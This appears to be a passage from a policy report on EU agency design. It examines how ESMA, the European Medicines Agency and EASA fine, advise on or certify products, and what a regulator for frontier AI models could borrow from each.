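The rules on rating agencies give ESMA strong powers but little discretion in using them. When its supervisors find signs of a serious breach, ESMA must appoint an independent investigating officer from its staff. The officer must have had no part in supervising or registering the company, and must hear the company's side before sending the file to ESMA's Board of Supervisors. The heads of the national regulators sit on this board and vote on whether the company committed an infringement. They can only find infringements listed in an annex to the regulation, which covers several dozen failures, such as poor record-keeping or missing safeguards against conflicts of interest.

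If the company acted intentionally or negligently, the board must fine it. The regulation sets a range for each type of infringement, and the highest range runs from €500,000 to €750,000. The basic amount falls near the bottom of the range for companies with turnover below €10 million and near the top for those with turnover above €50 million. A second annex lists adjustments to the basic amount. For example, an infringement that lasted more than six months adds 50%, one that revealed systemic weaknesses in the company adds 120%, and intent adds 100%. Reporting the problem promptly and completely takes off 60%, and voluntary steps to prevent a repeat take off 40%. The fine cannot exceed 20% of the company's turnover in the previous year.

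In July 2018 ESMA used this scheme against five Nordic banks: Danske Bank, Nordea, SEB, Swedbank and Handelsbanken. For years they had sent clients research that included "shadow ratings", their own opinions of borrowers' creditworthiness on a scale like the rating agencies'. ESMA decided that these were credit ratings and that the banks had negligently issued them without registering. The range for this infringement was €300,000 to €450,000. Each bank's calculation went as follows:

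1. Turnover was far above €50 million, so the basic amount was €450,000.
2. The infringement had lasted more than six months, which added €225,000.
3. The bank had voluntarily taken steps to prevent a repeat, which took off €180,000.
4. The fine was €495,000.

By law, each adjustment is applied separately to the basic amount. Multiplying them together would have given €405,000. Anyone with the two annexes and the facts could have checked the calculation.

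The banks appealed to the Board of Appeal, which ESMA shares with its two sister agencies and whose members are independent of all three. In February 2019 the board agreed with ESMA that the research counted as credit ratings but found that the banks had not been negligent. Without negligence there could be no fine, so the banks owed none of the €2.475 million. The formula had set the amount, but deciding whether the banks had been negligent required judgment, and the board replaced ESMA's judgment with its own.

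Article 23 of the regulation also forbids ESMA, the Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or the methods behind them. ESMA can check that a method is rigorous and that the agency compares its past grades with actual defaults, but it cannot order the agency to give France a better grade. This kept ESMA out of decisions about government ratings, which are the most political in the field because a downgrade can raise a government's borrowing costs in the middle of a crisis.

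An agency for frontier models could fairly easily copy ESMA's investigating officer, list of infringements and fine scale, but not Article 23, which bars ESMA from interfering with the content of ratings or methodologies. Checking whether a provider followed its own testing procedure resembles ESMA's work, but someone must also judge whether the model itself is too dangerous to sell. Rating methods can also be checked against decades of defaults, while evaluators have no similar record of AI catastrophes against which to check their tests.

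However, the formula also keeps fines low. If every aggravating factor except repetition applied to the most serious type of infringement, the fine would be about €4 million, whereas the AI Act's ceiling for a very large company runs to billions. The amounts for trade repositories were even smaller. When ESMA fined one of them, DTCC Derivatives Repository, in 2016 for failing to give regulators immediate access to trading data, the highest basic amount was €20,000, and three aggravating factors brought the fine to only €64,000. Lawmakers raised the upper limit tenfold in 2019, but ESMA could not raise it itself. A law on frontier models could avoid this problem by setting the basic amounts as percentages of turnover.

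### A slow start

ESMA took its first public action against a rating agency in June 2014, when it censured Standard & Poor's for weak internal controls. In November 2011 the company had mistakenly told some subscribers that it had downgraded France. ESMA did not fine it. ESMA imposed its first fine in June 2015, four years after it took over supervision, when it fined DBRS, a much smaller agency than the three market leaders, €30,000.

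The fines then grew. Fitch paid €1.38 million in 2016, partly because employees had passed on information about coming changes to countries' ratings. Moody's companies in Germany and the UK paid €1.24 million in 2017 over ratings of public bodies, including the EU itself. In 2019 ESMA fined three Fitch companies €5.13 million because a shareholder also sat on the boards of companies that Fitch rated, and in 2021 it fined five Moody's companies €3.7 million over similar conflicts of interest. These fines are fairly large by the standards of the annexes, but Moody's 2021 fine was less than a tenth of 1% of its worldwide revenue that year, which was more than $6 billion. The publicity probably did more harm, since a rating agency's business depends on its reputation.

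Rating agencies pay for their own supervision. Under fee rules from 2012, the larger ones shared ESMA's costs in proportion to their turnover, while those with revenue below €10 million paid no annual fee. ESMA as a whole grew from roughly 75 staff at the end of 2011 to about 200 five years later, but many of them drafted technical standards or coordinated national regulators rather than supervising companies. Charging fees does not make specialists easier to find, and it makes the supervisor's income depend on the companies it supervises. A fixed fee formula reduces the risk that companies will use this as leverage, because they cannot threaten to pay less.

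The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, concluded in its special report 22/2015 that ESMA had laid good foundations for supervising rating agencies in a short time but was not yet fully effective. The auditors could not always trace how ESMA had assessed an agency's rating methods at registration, or why it had changed its view of a risk. They also found that some high-risk areas had received too little attention. An AI regulator should take the criticism about records seriously, because a supervisor that cannot reconstruct how it reached a technical judgement will struggle to defend it before a board of appeal.

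All of ESMA's fines above €1 million came after the audit. The audit had only a limited role in this, because the 2016 case against Fitch concerned conduct from years earlier and was probably well under way when the auditors reported. A simpler explanation is that ESMA needed about five years to learn how to build a case.

### The plan to supervise exchanges and clearing houses

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to extend ESMA's supervision to companies at the centre of national financial systems. Its market integration and supervision package covers significant stock exchanges and other trading venues, significant clearing houses, significant securities depositories, which hold shares and bonds and transfer them between owners, and every provider of crypto-asset services. The usual argument is that the same EU rules produce different results in different countries. Hallak (2026) explains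 in *Capital markets integration and supervision*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that most of the rules are in directives, which leave national authorities room to interpret them. The stakeholder group cites a count of 52 national authorities, organised in 16 different ways, from a European Central Bank (ECB) paper.

The package would also change who decides inside ESMA. An executive board, with a chair and five independent full-time members, would make decisions about individual companies. The heads of national regulators would still decide on draft rules, and could block the executive board's main decisions only by a reinforced qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (April 2026), the executive board could also give direct instructions to a national authority, or to a company that authority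 supervises, in certain cross-border cases where the authority had failed to act or had supervised badly.

In May, ESMA's chair told Parliament's economic committee that ESMA had "nearly fifteen years" of experience in building direct supervision and had delivered on each mandate (Ross, 2026, *ECON hearing on the MISP*). She warned against compromises that would leave ESMA and national authorities with overlapping powers, because nobody would know who was accountable. Her warning is fair, although she has an obvious interest in a larger ESMA. The stakeholder group, whose members disagreed about the package, also wanted a clear division of responsibilities. Some members feared that a large, rapid expansion of ESMA's supervision to very different kinds of company would take supervisors further from the markets they oversee and raise costs that investors might end up paying.

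The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 9 April 2026* (2026), which drew on the ECB's experience as a banking supervisor, supported the plan, including ESMA's powers to investigate and impose sanctions, but called sufficient staff and funding "indispensable". The ECB also wanted a carefully sequenced transfer, to give ESMA time to build capacity, and a clear statement of how many people ESMA and the national authorities would each contribute. The Commission's timetable already includes some sequencing, since ESMA would take on significant clearing houses a year after the law entered into force and the other companies later.

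Governments had several objections, which the Council's April note sets out:

- Supervising every crypto company from Paris seemed disproportionate when some are small and purely local.
- Nobody agreed on what made an exchange "significant", and some governments feared for their local markets.
- ESMA would supervise clearing houses and depositories, but the costs of rescuing or closing one would stay with its home country.
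- The executive board would have wide freedom to decide how ESMA works with national authorities from day to day, for example through joint teams or local offices.

The point about rescue costs is the most convincing, because a government that may have to pay for a supervisor's mistakes has good reason to want control over the supervisor. Euroclear, a depository in Belgium, holds about €200 billion of Russia's frozen reserves. According to Mulder (2026) in *EU Friday*, a public affairs consultancy's newsletter, the Belgian prime minister argues that supervision from Brussels makes Belgian taxpayers a little less likely to have to cover those assets if their owners get them back.

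The Commission argued, reasonably, that the crypto business is cross-border by nature and so new that the EU could build expertise centrally from the start, before 27 countries each built their own. ESMA came to supervise rating agencies and trade repositories in the same way. But by 8 June, when the Council of the EU issued another note with the same title, a broad majority of governments wanted ESMA to supervise only significant crypto companies. Ministers had largely accepted the executive board but wanted national authorities to have more influence over it. One option was to let a national authority sit and vote on the board whenever the board discussed a company from that authority's country.

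### The lawyers' opinion and the deal among governments

Between those two notes, the Council's Legal Service, which advises the governments, gave its opinion on the package. *Some of ESMA’s empowerments need further framing, legal service says* (Roux, 2026) reported on 27 May that the lawyers thought the new powers could respect the balance of powers between EU institutions if they were adjusted to be sufficiently constrained, or "further framed". The balance of powers is the *Meroni* principle, and tighter framing is the remedy from the short-selling judgment. The lawyers therefore did not rule out an EU agency supervising a stock exchange, but they wanted the governments to write its powers more carefully.

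The power to instruct national authorities and the companies they supervise probably needs this most, because "supervisory shortcomings" could mean almost anything. The executive board's freedom to design its own working arrangements looks like a less serious legal problem, because deciding whether to send a joint team or open a local office doesn't settle any question of economic policy.

Finance ministers reached a deal on 9 October, which the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) presents as the centrepiece of the EU's plan to deepen its capital markets. The deal kept the executive board and would have ESMA supervise the most significant cross-border trading venues and the major clearing houses and depositories. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026), the only crypto companies ESMA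 would supervise at first are the most significant cross-border ones, and the Commission would have to review the criteria for trading venues after two years.

Mulder is scornful. He estimates that ESMA would get ten to fifteen crypto companies, and he reports that the German regulator BaFin would keep supervising Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange. The definition of "significant" would therefore leave out one of Europe's largest exchange groups, which is odd. The Board of Supervisors, where the national regulators sit, could also pause most of the executive board's decisions, a power Mulder calls a handbrake. This comes close to the overlapping authority that Ross warned about in May.

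Only Belgium abstained. Luxembourg, which has a large fund industry, accepted the compromise, according to Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026). Austria's finance ministry also accepted it, but said the deal had not met all of its concerns (APA-OTS, *Marterbauer*, 2026). A Euronext-led group of companies that want a single supervisor criticised the deal and asked for a transition of no more than a year, according to *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform* (Srinivasan, 2026). Euronext runs exchanges in several countries and now answers to several national regulators, so it has a commercial reason to want a quick transition. ESMA's slow start with rating agencies suggests that a year would be a very short time to prepare to supervise large exchanges well.

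Parliament wants ESMA to have more supervisory power. Its lead negotiator on the main regulation, the German conservative Markus Ferber, sounded cautious in June, saying that centralisation "is not an end in itself" (Agence Europe's *European Parliament rapporteurs aligned with European Commission objectives*). But Roux (2026), in *More centralized oversight of EU financial markets in lawmaker Ferber's sights*, had already predicted that he would seek more central supervision of clearing houses and depositories. On 7 December 2026 Parliament's economic committee voted to put all of them under ESMA, whatever their size, as Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l’Esma* reports. The committee also adopted a mandate to negotiate with the Council, according to the EPP Group's *Build a real European capital market for European companies*. The fund managers' association,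 EFAMA, complained in *Latest Parliament report takes the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) that a draft from June would make ESMA an extra supervisor for fund managers.

In March, national leaders asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. The committee votes three weeks before that deadline, so the agreement will almost certainly be late.

### How much of the dispute was about Meroni

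The Legal Service's opinion shows that *Meroni* still has practical force. Its lawyers considered some powers in the Commission's draft too loose and asked for tighter wording, although no court had objected. But most of the governments' changes have little to do with discretion.

Deutsche Börse is the clearest example. ESMA's discretion in supervising an exchange depends on the rules it applies, which are the same in Frankfurt and Amsterdam. Removing one company from the list reduces ESMA's importance but does not define its powers more precisely.

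The handbrake does not solve a *Meroni* problem either. If the executive board had too much discretion, letting the national regulators on ESMA's Board of Supervisors pause its decisions would only move that discretion elsewhere within the agency. In bank resolution, by contrast, the Commission and the Council, which are outside the resolution agency, have the final say.

On crypto, the more modest plan, for ESMA to supervise only "significant" providers, was harder to defend under *Meroni* than supervision of every provider, because somebody would have to decide what "significant" means. Some governments wanted purely numerical criteria, which could also ease the legal problem by removing most of that choice.

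The governments' language suggests how the legal argument helped them. The April note reports concerns about "institutional balance", a phrase from the case law on delegation, but uses them to support closer involvement of the national regulators on the Board of Supervisors. National regulators are not among the institutions whose balance *Meroni* protects. A minister who wants to keep a domestic exchange under domestic supervision will find it easier to talk about institutional balance than about the exchange. The Legal Service's advice may still be right, and the same governments openly stated their worries about money and local markets.

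One can test any such objection by asking whether the proposed remedy would narrow what the agency may decide. Clearer triggers for ESMA's instructions to national authorities would do so, as would numerical thresholds, but leaving out Deutsche Börse would not.

The politics would be different for frontier models because the AI Act already gives their supervision to the Commission alone. A new agency would take power from the Commission rather than from national regulators, and no finance ministry would have to pay for a failed clearing house. However, the EU cannot normally create an agency unless the Commission proposes it.

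## Scientific opinion without the final decision: the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the whole EU, but it cannot approve them. Its main scientific committee gives an opinion, and the Commission then decides whether the company may sell the medicine. ESMA, by contrast, can fine a company without asking the Commission. An AI agency designed like the EMA would test frontier models and recommend what to do about them, and the Commission would make every binding decision.

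### Thirty years of preparation

The first European medicines directive, of 26 January 1965, was a response to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The directive banned the sale of any medicine that a national authority had not authorised. Authorities had to refuse a medicine if it was harmful in normal use, lacked proven efficacy or did not contain what the company declared. A company still had to apply separately in each country.

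Two directives of 1975 went further. One set common rules for the tests and trials companies had to carry out, and the other created a committee of experts from the national authorities. A company with an authorisation in one country could ask others to accept it. If they objected, the committee gave an opinion, which was not binding. Companies made only five or six such applications a year, according to PharmTech's *Collaboration and Innovation in European Medicine Regulation*.

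From 1987, national authorities had to send biotechnology medicines to the committee before making their own decisions. Under this system, later called the concertation procedure, they could still ignore the committee's opinion, but they now examined the same evidence at the same time. Biotechnology was a sensible place to start because it was new to every national authority, as credit rating agencies later were to financial regulators.

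Regulation 2309/93 created the agency and a single authorisation valid in every member state. The agency opened in London on 26 January 1995 and moved to Amsterdam in 2019 because of Brexit (Historical Archives of the European Union, *European Medicines Agency*). The expert committee, twenty years old when the agency opened, became part of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) replaced the 1993 law and made the central procedure compulsory for more medicines, including new treatments for cancer, diabetes and HIV.

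### One application from filing to decision

Suppose a company wants to sell a new cancer medicine. It sends EMA its laboratory results, manufacturing details and clinical trials. The committee, on which every member state has a seat, chooses two of its members as rapporteur and co-rapporteur to lead the assessment. Their teams come mostly from national authorities. The application then goes through these steps:

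1. The two teams assess the evidence separately and write independent reports, by about day 80.
2. By day 120 the committee sends the company a list of questions.
3. The clock stops while the company answers, usually for three months.
4. The committee studies the answers and can send further questions around day 180. The clock stops again, usually for a month.
5. By day 210 the committee adopts its opinion, by majority vote if its members cannot agree.
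6. The Commission drafts a decision, representatives of the member states vote on the draft, and the Commission adopts it. This takes about 67 days.

A company that receives a negative opinion can ask the committee to re-examine the medicine with a different rapporteur and co-rapporteur.

The assessment usually takes about a year including clock stops, according to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*. Companies account for much of the delay. Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reported that in 2022 the average time on hold was longer than the average assessment. For medicines of major interest to public health, EMA can shorten the 210-day limit to 150 days.

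An AI regulator could easily copy the agency's practice of getting two separate first reports. If two teams tested the same model without seeing each other's work, a dispute over how many attempts the model should get would come up before anyone had proposed a measure.

### Who produces and checks the evidence

The applicant company produces nearly all the evidence. The Court of First Instance confirmed in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002) that the applicant has to prove its medicine works and is safe. In that case, the Commission told the judges that the committee's task did not include running studies to generate more data.

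EMA has no inspectorate or testing laboratory of its own. When the committee asks for an inspection of a factory or a hospital that ran a trial, national inspectors carry it out, even if the site is outside the EU. Public laboratories in the member states test samples. EMA and the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines in Strasbourg, which belongs to the Council of Europe rather than the EU, together coordinate the testing of medicines already on sale.

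EMA's assessors have traditionally worked from the company's study reports and statistical tables. They could ask for more analyses, but unlike statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, they did not routinely recalculate the results from each patient's data. In September 2022 EMA began a pilot, planned to cover about ten applications, to test whether its assessments would improve if it analysed patient data itself.

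EMA, a respected regulator, can rely heavily on companies' own tests because the law specifies how companies must run them and inspectors can check that they comply. This is encouraging for an AI regulator with few engineers, but nobody has written equivalent rules for frontier models.

### A decision the Commission cannot check

EMA's role satisfies the *Meroni* doctrine because its committee only advises, while the Commission makes the decision and defends it in court. In its 2024 judgment on bank resolution, the Court of Justice similarly relied on the Commission having the final say.

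One concern is that the Commission has no scientists who could redo the committee's work. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, addressed this in *Artegodan* (T-74/00 and related cases), which concerned amphetamine-like appetite suppressants. In 1996 the committee found that patients lost 2 to 5 kg on average in the short term and that the medicines carried a risk of a usually fatal lung disease, but it recommended keeping them on the market with changes to their official product information. In 1999 it concluded that the medicines lacked efficacy, because an obesity treatment had to work in the long term. The Commission ordered the member states to withdraw them in March 2000, and the manufacturers sued.

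The Court said that the Commission "is not in a position to carry out scientific assessments" of medicines. It accepted this because the committee exists to supply the science, but held that if the committee's opinion is unlawful, the Commission's decision is unlawful too. Judges will not replace the committee's scientific view with their own, but they check whether the committee worked properly, whether its opinion is consistent and whether its reasons connect the findings to the conclusion. If the committee departs significantly from the company's expert reports, it must explain why, especially when the science is uncertain. The judges review the Commission's own choice of measure only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion.

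The Court of First Instance ruled for the manufacturers. It held that the Commission lacked the power to order these withdrawals and that the orders were unjustified in any case. The committee had used the same data in 1999 as in 1996 and relied on a supposed new consensus among doctors. The court held that, under the directive, a new consensus could not justify withdrawing an authorised medicine unless new data supported it. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 because the Commission had lacked the power, and did not rule on the scientific question.

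Evaluation methods for AI change much faster than treatments for obesity. If the Commission ordered a model off the market because evaluators had adopted a stricter pass mark, the provider would probably cite *Artegodan*. The provider's case would be weaker than the drug companies' because no authority ever approved its model and a new round of testing produces new data.

In practice the Commission nearly always follows EMA's opinion. In 2024 it declined to adopt a negative opinion on Translarna, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and asked EMA's committee to consider a wider range of evidence. The committee reached the same conclusion, and in March 2025 the Commission refused to renew the authorisation. So the Commission can make the scientists reconsider, but it is reluctant to overrule them.

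*Artegodan* suggests that an AI agency could lawfully advise a Commission that had no evaluators of its own. The Commission would be free to disagree with the agency but would seldom know enough to do so.

Mistakes in choosing experts can also lead a court to annul the Commission's decision. EMA's committee can set up scientific advisory groups for particular kinds of treatment and delegate tasks to them, under rules quoted in a 2024 judgment on BAILII. In that case, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because EMA had consulted a specially assembled group of experts during the re-examination instead of its standing group on psychiatry. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts, and it runs a similar risk if it departs from its own selection rules.

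Medicines law leaves less room for policy than the AI Act does. Authorities must base their decisions on quality, safety and efficacy, and public health takes precedence over economic interests. Lawmakers have therefore settled the conflict between safety and industry interests that makes AI decisions so political. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. The Court of First Instance distinguished scientific advice from the authority's choice of a level of protection. But the committee judges in its opinion whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, so in practice the scientists also make much of that choice.

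Lawmakers do let EMA take a few binding decisions itself, such as which studies in children a company must carry out. When they revised the law, the Commission wanted EMA to also decide which medicines qualify for the incentives for rare diseases, as Citeline's *EU Proposes To Chop EMA Committees, Drop Five-Year Renewals* reported. One condition is that the disease affects no more than five in 10,000 people in the EU. A numerical limit like this makes it easier to give a decision to an agency.

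### Five years on Roche, and no fine

EMA cannot fine companies. Under Regulation 658/2007, it investigates suspected breaches of the duties that come with a central authorisation and reports to the Commission, which can fine the company up to 5% of its EU turnover.

The first case began in 2012, when the British medicines regulator inspected the Swiss company Roche. Inspectors found that Roche had not properly passed on 80,000 reports of possible side effects, 15,161 of them involving deaths, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. The reports did not show that Roche's products had caused those deaths, since seriously ill patients often die while taking a medicine. But regulators need such reports to find out whether a medicine is causing deaths.

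EMA opened the infringement procedure against Roche on 23 October 2012 at the Commission's request. The procedure covered 19 medicines, according to EMA's *Infringement procedure against Roche*. EMA completed one inquiry and reported to the Commission, then carried out a second. Van Bael & Bellis' *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017) reports that the Commission closed the case without a penalty on 15 December 2017 because it was satisfied with Roche's corrective measures.

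The procedure arguably worked if the aim was to repair Roche's reporting system, but a five-year investigation that ends without a fine is a weak deterrent to other companies. Dividing the work between two bodies probably added to the delay, since EMA had to do more work after the file went to the Commission. But the division cannot fully explain the delay, because ESMA decides on fines by itself and still took four years to impose its first one.

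Delays in imposing fines matter less for medicines because the Commission can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. AI providers have no authorisation to lose, so an AI regulator depends more on fines and orders. If a case took five years, the model that prompted it would probably be long obsolete.

### Borrowed experts and company fees

EMA had fewer than a hundred staff at the end of 1995, and most of its first-year funding came from the EU budget. By 2024 it had about 900 staff and a budget of nearly €480 million, about nine-tenths of which came from fees.

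Most of EMA's scientific capacity is outside its own offices. The agency started with two scientific committees, with members from 15 member states. It now has seven committees, more than 30 working parties and a pool of several thousand experts. Around 50 national authorities belong to its network, according to EMA's *The European Medicines Agency* (2016). EMA gives them part of its fee income to pay for the assessors who do the detailed work.

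This arrangement let EMA begin work with a small staff, because the national authorities had employed medicines assessors for decades. An AI agency could recruit from universities, companies and existing testing institutes, but it could not rely on 27 national authorities already staffed with experienced evaluators of frontier models. This shortage is the main reason EMA's quick start would be hard to repeat.

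EMA's fees would be difficult to copy too. A drug company pays because it needs an authorisation, but AI providers do not apply for one, so an AI agency would need an annual charge like the one rating agencies pay to ESMA. EMA's arrangement is also awkward because its income depends on companies continuing to apply.

### The reform of 2026

Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028. That is more than five and a half years after the Commission proposed the reform in April 2023.

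The reform keeps EMA's opinion separate from the Commission's decision but speeds up both. EMA's standard assessment falls from 210 days to 180. The Commission's decision should take 46 days instead of 67, although that target appears only in the recitals, as Ropes & Gray's *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026) notes. Together the two stages would take 226 days instead of 277, not counting the time companies spend answering questions.

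Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reports that EMA will also cut its committees for human medicines from five to two, one to assess medicines and one to monitor their safety. Committees should then pass fewer files between them, but specialists may lose influence. EPTRI, a network for research on children's medicines, worries about whether EMA will keep permanent expertise in that field. An AI agency would also have to decide whether to have separate groups for, say, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

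### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The biggest difference is that nobody may sell a medicine before approval. A drug company that is slow to answer EMA's questions loses sales, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. A provider can sell a frontier model without the Commission's approval, and it keeps earning money while the AI Office waits for documents or access. Fines can make delay expensive, but only after the Commission has proved a breach.

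The AI Act therefore has more in common with the rules for medicines already on sale. A company must prove that its medicine is safe to get it authorised, but after that the authority must justify withdrawing the authorisation. *Artegodan* set a fairly modest standard for withdrawal, requiring "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts, even if scientists remain uncertain. The AI Act lets the Commission request safeguards only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard sounds similar, and a court might well use the medicines cases to interpret it.

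The EU could introduce approval for frontier models, but copying EMA's timetable would be a mistake. With the usual four months of clock-stops, a medicine takes about 13 months from application to decision, and even after the reform it would take more than 11. Providers often replace a frontier model sooner than that. A shorter procedure might work, but regulators and providers would need to agree on the tests in advance.

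The EU adopted common standards for medicine trials twenty years before EMA opened, and assessors of a new cancer medicine broadly agree on what makes a good trial. They also know what the medicine is for and which patients will take it. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its evaluators cannot weigh one benefit against one list of side effects.

A medicine's composition is also fixed, and the company needs approval for important changes. An AI provider can update its model after an evaluation, and customers can connect it to tools that the evaluators never tried. An opinion on an AI model would have to specify the version and test conditions, and it would need updating when either changed.

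AI evaluators have one large advantage over EMA because they can repeat the company's tests. Repeating a drug trial could take years and would expose more patients to risk. Evaluators with proper access to a model can rerun a set of hacking tasks on an isolated computer in days without harming anyone. An AI agency should therefore rely less on company data than EMA does. It could, for example, rerun a sample of each provider's tests itself.

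## Certification: how the aviation agency EASA came to decide in its own name

An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of airliner in the EU until the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has certified its design. EASA issues the certificate itself, whereas the medicines agency only advises the Commission. EASA can also ground every aircraft of a type at short notice. Few EU agencies have as much power over a product. When EASA began using this power, it had almost no engineers of its own.

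### Common codes without legal force

Because Airbus built its aircraft in several countries, separate national design rules became increasingly awkward. In 1970 European regulators began writing common codes for large aircraft and engines through a body later called the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA). From 1987 its work also covered operations, maintenance and pilot licensing. Experts from the national authorities assessed new aircraft together, but the JAA's codes were only "recommended common practice", as Flight International put it, until a country wrote them into its own law.

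EU countries had to apply harmonised technical standards from 1992, but they interpreted them differently. In EASA's view, this made regulation less efficient and compliance more expensive. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK also added their own requirements. According to the aviation journalist Wastnage, an American manufacturers' association estimated that approval through the JAA took about three times as long as approval by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The association wanted a simpler system, so its estimate may be too high, but one manufacturer, Raytheon, had bypassed the JAA and asked individual countries to approve a business jet.

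### Opening without engineers

The European Parliament and Council created EASA in July 2002 through *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002*, with certification to start on 28 September 2003. EASA could issue, amend, suspend and revoke certificates for aircraft designs, and could carry out inspections "itself or through national aviation authorities or qualified entities". It badly needed their help, because it had 11 consultants and no technicians when its first director, Patrick Goudou, arrived four weeks before certification was due to start.

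EASA had the legal power to certify from its first day, but national staff were still making the technical judgements. EASA passed companies' applications to the JAA, which shared them out among national experts. The JAA had "the expertise, but not the power", Goudou told Wastnage. EASA issued its first type certificate, for a family of helicopter engines, in December 2003. By the end of that month Goudou had signed about 2,000 documents himself, because he could not yet delegate the task. That is more than 20 a day, so he cannot have examined most of them closely.

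This was less risky than it sounds, because largely the same people were assessing the aircraft as the month before. It also let EASA handle a large volume of work with few staff of its own. EASA (2023) counts more than 20,000 certificates by the end of 2005, when the European Parliament's *2005 discharge* (2006) records only 153 staff.

EASA then brought certification work in-house, starting with the most important projects. Its 2008 work programme (EASA, 2007) left smaller projects to others, including the national authorities. By the end of 2008, its own staff did 63% of certification work, according to EASA's *Annual Report 2008*. But it was still short of staff. That year it completed only 72% of its planned work on the safety of aircraft already in service, and it cut its target for new rules and opinions from 41 to 16.

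Lawmakers still extended EASA's remit. A 2008 regulation added airline operations, pilot licences and oversight of foreign airlines. The JAA closed in June 2009, and that October an amendment added airports and air traffic management. The 2018 regulation that now governs EASA let it certify air traffic control equipment, and let countries or companies transfer some national oversight to it. The detailed rules on air traffic equipment came only in September 2023, and the first applications arrived in 2024.

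EASA's staff grew quickly at first, to 362 in 2007 (European Parliament, *2007 discharge*) and 442 in 2008. Its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) provides for 830 people, including contract staff and seconded national experts. EASA still bought nearly 83,000 hours of work from national authorities and other approved bodies in 2024, for €24.5 million (*Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2024*, 2025). Those hours equal the work of about 52 full-time staff.

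Manufacturers pay for most of EASA's work through fees. EASA's fee income was €8.6 million in 2005 and €135 million in 2024, and it expects €171 million in 2026, about two-thirds of its budget. The EU contributes another €45 million. In 2006 certification cost about €48 million but brought in only €35 million, according to an EU auditors' report summarised in the European Parliament's *2006 discharge*. EASA was still short of money two decades later, and it recently proposed new fees intended to cover all its costs (ERA's *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026*).

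### From application to certificate

The Airbus A321XLR is a good example of the procedure. EASA certified this long-range airliner in July 2024 after five years' work. Airbus had built an extra fuel tank into the rear fuselage, close to the passengers, and the existing rules were not written for such a design.

EASA first tells the applicant which requirements its design must meet. This list, the certification basis, normally consists of the published specifications in force on the date of the application. If a design has unusual features, EASA adds special conditions, as it did for the A321XLR's fuel tank. The applicant therefore knows early what it has to prove. For a large aircraft, the specifications stay fixed for five years unless EASA finds a good reason to change them.

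The company then proposes a means of showing compliance with each requirement, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a flight test, and EASA has to agree to the plan. EASA can't check every result, so it decides on its "level of involvement" in each part of the project based on how likely the company is to miss a problem and how serious the consequences would be. EASA may accept an experienced company's paperwork for a familiar cabin door, but its engineers will want to read the analysis and attend the fire tests if the company puts a fuel tank in a new place.

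EASA may witness any test or carry it out with its own pilots. Before a test, the company must confirm that the part or aircraft matches the design it wants approved.

Once the company has declared that the design complies and EASA is satisfied, EASA issues the type certificate. It remains responsible for the design as long as the aircraft flies. Manufacturers and airlines report faults, and if EASA finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, which can order a repair, an inspection or a halt to flights. It issued 296 of these directives in 2024, plus 20 emergency directives.

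The specifications also limit how often failures may occur, and EASA's guidance for large aircraft sets these limits by severity. A "major" failure, which noticeably increases the crew's workload, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, may occur only about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records:

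1. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Failures in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours.
3. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures.
4. If all of them together may cause one accident in 10 million hours, each may occur only once in a billion.

The third step is admittedly arbitrary, but the first two depend on decades of flying.

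### Relying on the manufacturer's engineers

A company that wants to certify an airliner must first obtain a design organisation approval. EASA checks that the company has competent staff, a reliable way of verifying its designs and internal auditors who monitor the whole process. Specialist engineers inside the company review their colleagues' calculations and tests and sign that the design meets the requirements. An approved company can approve minor changes and repairs without applying to EASA.

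At the end of 2024 EASA oversaw 330 approved design organisations. Six of them had more than 1,000 design staff each, or over 6,000 in total, while EASA had fewer than 800 staff for all its work. EASA could not recheck all the design work of those six companies even if it did nothing else.

The engineers who verify a design are employed by the company that wants to sell it, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. An engineer who raises a problem late in a project may delay deliveries worth billions, and her manager is aware of this. Approval rules are meant to protect her independence, but the regulator sees only some of the pressure on her. Oversight can also fall behind. In 2023 EASA approved only 59% of its end-of-cycle reports on design organisations within two months of the due date, though this rose to 84% in 2024.

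A regulator that mostly reads other people's conclusions may gradually lose the ability to question them. EASA recognised a similar danger when it outsourced the supervision of maintenance companies. In 2008 its own experts kept a limited number of approvals "in order to maintain and develop the expertise" they needed to manage the national authorities' work (EASA).

### Why an agency may decide this much

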